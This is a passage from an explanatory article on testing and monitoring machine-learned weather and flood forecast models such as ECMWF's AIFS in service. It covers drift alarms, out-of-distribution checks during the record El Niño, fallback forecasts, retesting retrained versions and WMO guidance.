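The premium would cover half of the expected loss. Even at the true flood rate, more than half of all 30-year periods would pass without a flood, and the insurer would have no reason to doubt the model. Checking the model's predictions against claims at one site would therefore take far too long. The insurer could instead pool data from hundreds of sites in different river basins, or compare the emulator's rainfall with rain gauges and several physics-based models before setting a price. For cyclones, it should first check peak winds, which recent learned ensembles still underestimate.

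A town council can protect itself by asking which model and version produced each number, what period and events the reviewers tested the model on, and what uses its developers ruled out. If nobody can answer, the council should treat the number as untested.

### Monitoring a model in service

The first task is to compare every forecast with what happened. A monthly average is slow to reveal a small, steady error, so monitoring software can keep a running total instead:

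Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the day's forecast minus the observation, and k is an error small enough to ignore. Suppose k is 0.25°C and the alarm sounds when S passes 5°C. If a model becomes 0.75°C too warm, S rises by 0.5°C a day on average and passes 5°C after about 11 days. Random errors will sometimes set off the alarm too, so the staff should choose k and the alarm level by running the check on past years. A second total with the sign of e reversed would catch a model that has become too cold.

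This works for daily temperatures but poorly for rare events. The health service's Model B catches 90% of dangerous days. If a fault cut that to 60%, the model would still catch both dangerous days in more than a third of summers that had two. The service should therefore also check forecasts of related but more frequent events, such as moderately hot days, and share results with other cities that use the same model.

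A second alarm can warn that the model's inputs are unlike its training data. The simplest version checks whether any input lies outside its past range. A better one also recognises strange combinations, using the *Mahalanobis distance*:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds today's inputs, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. Suppose sea temperature and the humidity above it have a correlation of 0.9, and each is two standard deviations from its average. If both are high, D² is about 4. If the sea is very warm and the air very dry, D² is 80, although neither value is extreme by itself. A network with millions of inputs would need a summary of them, such as averages over large regions, and the summary could miss a local oddity.

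The present El Niño could trigger such an alarm. In October, WMO's *El Niño puts humanitarian weather services in the spotlight* (2026) warned that it could exceed the range of the monitoring charts for the past four decades. By 30 November it had broken records, and WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) expects it to last well into next year. AIFS ENS was trained on data up to 2024, which contain no El Niño of this strength. Its forecasts may still be good, since most of the weather in each one may resemble the training data, but users should check them more often than usual. The alarm may also fail to go off when a forecast is unreliable, because a storm that will become stronger than any in the training data may start from quite ordinary conditions.

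The river authority's purpose statement tells duty hydrologists to fall back on the physics-based forecast when the sea offshore is warmer than in any winter in the training data. As the ocean warms, this could happen in most winters, and the emulator would go unused unless its developers retrained and retested it. The staff should practise switching to the fallback and check that it does not depend on whatever failed. AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based model, for example, start from the same analysis, so an error in the analysis could spoil both forecasts. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental system, AI-DOP, that forecasts from observations without that analysis. If it proves good enough, it could provide a more independent check.

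A retrained model needs a new test, even if the developers have only fixed a fault. ECMWF describes the repaired AIFS Single as having "equivalent (but not identical) skill and bias", and a small change in the global average can hide a large one in a single valley. Users should keep a fixed set of past cases, including the worst storms and all known failures, and run each new version on them before switching to it. They will have to do this often, because learned models can change within months or even weeks, as Lowry told Meszaros, and ERA6 will give developers a reason to retrain almost all of them. Hersbach and colleagues expect to publish the ERA6 data from 2007 onwards first, so early users will have only about 20 years of it for both training and testing.

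Good records make it easier to decide whether to use a model and to monitor it in service. ECMWF puts a version number in every AIFS ENS forecast file, publishes scorecards comparing AIFS with the physics-based system, and has released AIFS Single openly with a guide to running it. Local users should also log every forecast they use in a decision, along with the model version, its input data, any alarm and what the staff did. If something goes wrong, they can then use the log to check whether the model failed or people ignored it.

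### What official bodies advise

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, supports the use of AI in forecasting. Its member states want AI to complement established forecasting and infrastructure rather than replace existing methods, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*. Their resolution also emphasises open data and open-source tools, and calls for ethical frameworks.

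More specific rules are under development. In June 2025, WMO's Executive Council planned technical guidelines for AI-based models in the network through which weather services share forecasts, and WMO set up an advisory group on AI. WMO's *Forecasting the Future* reports that the expert groups behind its planned model comparison are also concerned with fairness between regions. These are principles and plans, so for now a weather service has to set its own thresholds for accepting a model.

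In September 2026, Andrew Tupper, who leads WMO's early-warning services, urged Pacific forecasters to use AI but not to trust it blindly, because it can give a confident wrong answer when its data are poor (PINA, *‘Don’t switch your brain off’*, 2026). He also worries about people receiving conflicting warnings from apps, social media and the official service. A weather service that adopts a learned model should therefore decide which forecast is official before a cyclone arrives.

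### The cost of waiting

Testing a model takes time, and in the meantime people can die from weather it would have forecast. When the UN launched its Early Warnings for All programme in 2022, a third of the world's people had no early-warning coverage, mostly in the least developed countries and small island states. WMO (2023) also reports that only half of countries considered their warning systems adequate. Learned models could help because they are cheap to run, and a country that could never afford a supercomputer might be able to use them on modest hardware. Bouchet reports that in a trial by Asian and Pacific weather services, learned models generally forecast cyclone tracks better than traditional ones.

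Simple arithmetic supports some impatience. Suppose a good model would save B lives a year, a bad one would cost H, and there is a probability p that the model is bad. Using it during a year of testing saves lives on average if

(1 − p)B > pH

With B = 24 and p = 20%, waiting is better only if H, the number of deaths a bad model would cause each year, is more than 96. H is probably small in a country with no warnings, because it has little protection to lose. A country with good forecasts could lose much more by replacing them, so it should demand stronger evidence.

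However, p may be high and hard to estimate in these places, because they usually have few weather stations. False warnings also make people less likely to trust a later, correct one. Comparing the model with no forecast at all is often unfair, because a weather service may already be able to use global forecasts from centres such as ECMWF. In many places the missing part is a way to reach people and a plan for what they should do, which a better model does not provide.

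These objections are stronger reasons to limit the model's use than to wait. A weather service can allow a new model to add warnings but never to cancel them, which makes H much smaller, although false alarms remain. It can label the forecasts as experimental, have a local forecaster check each warning, and install a few rain gauges where a mistake would do the most harm. WMO is piloting AI flood forecasts in Nigeria, Vietnam, Uruguay and the Czech Republic. Such a pilot can provide some protection during the first flood season while collecting the local evidence the service needs before the next one.
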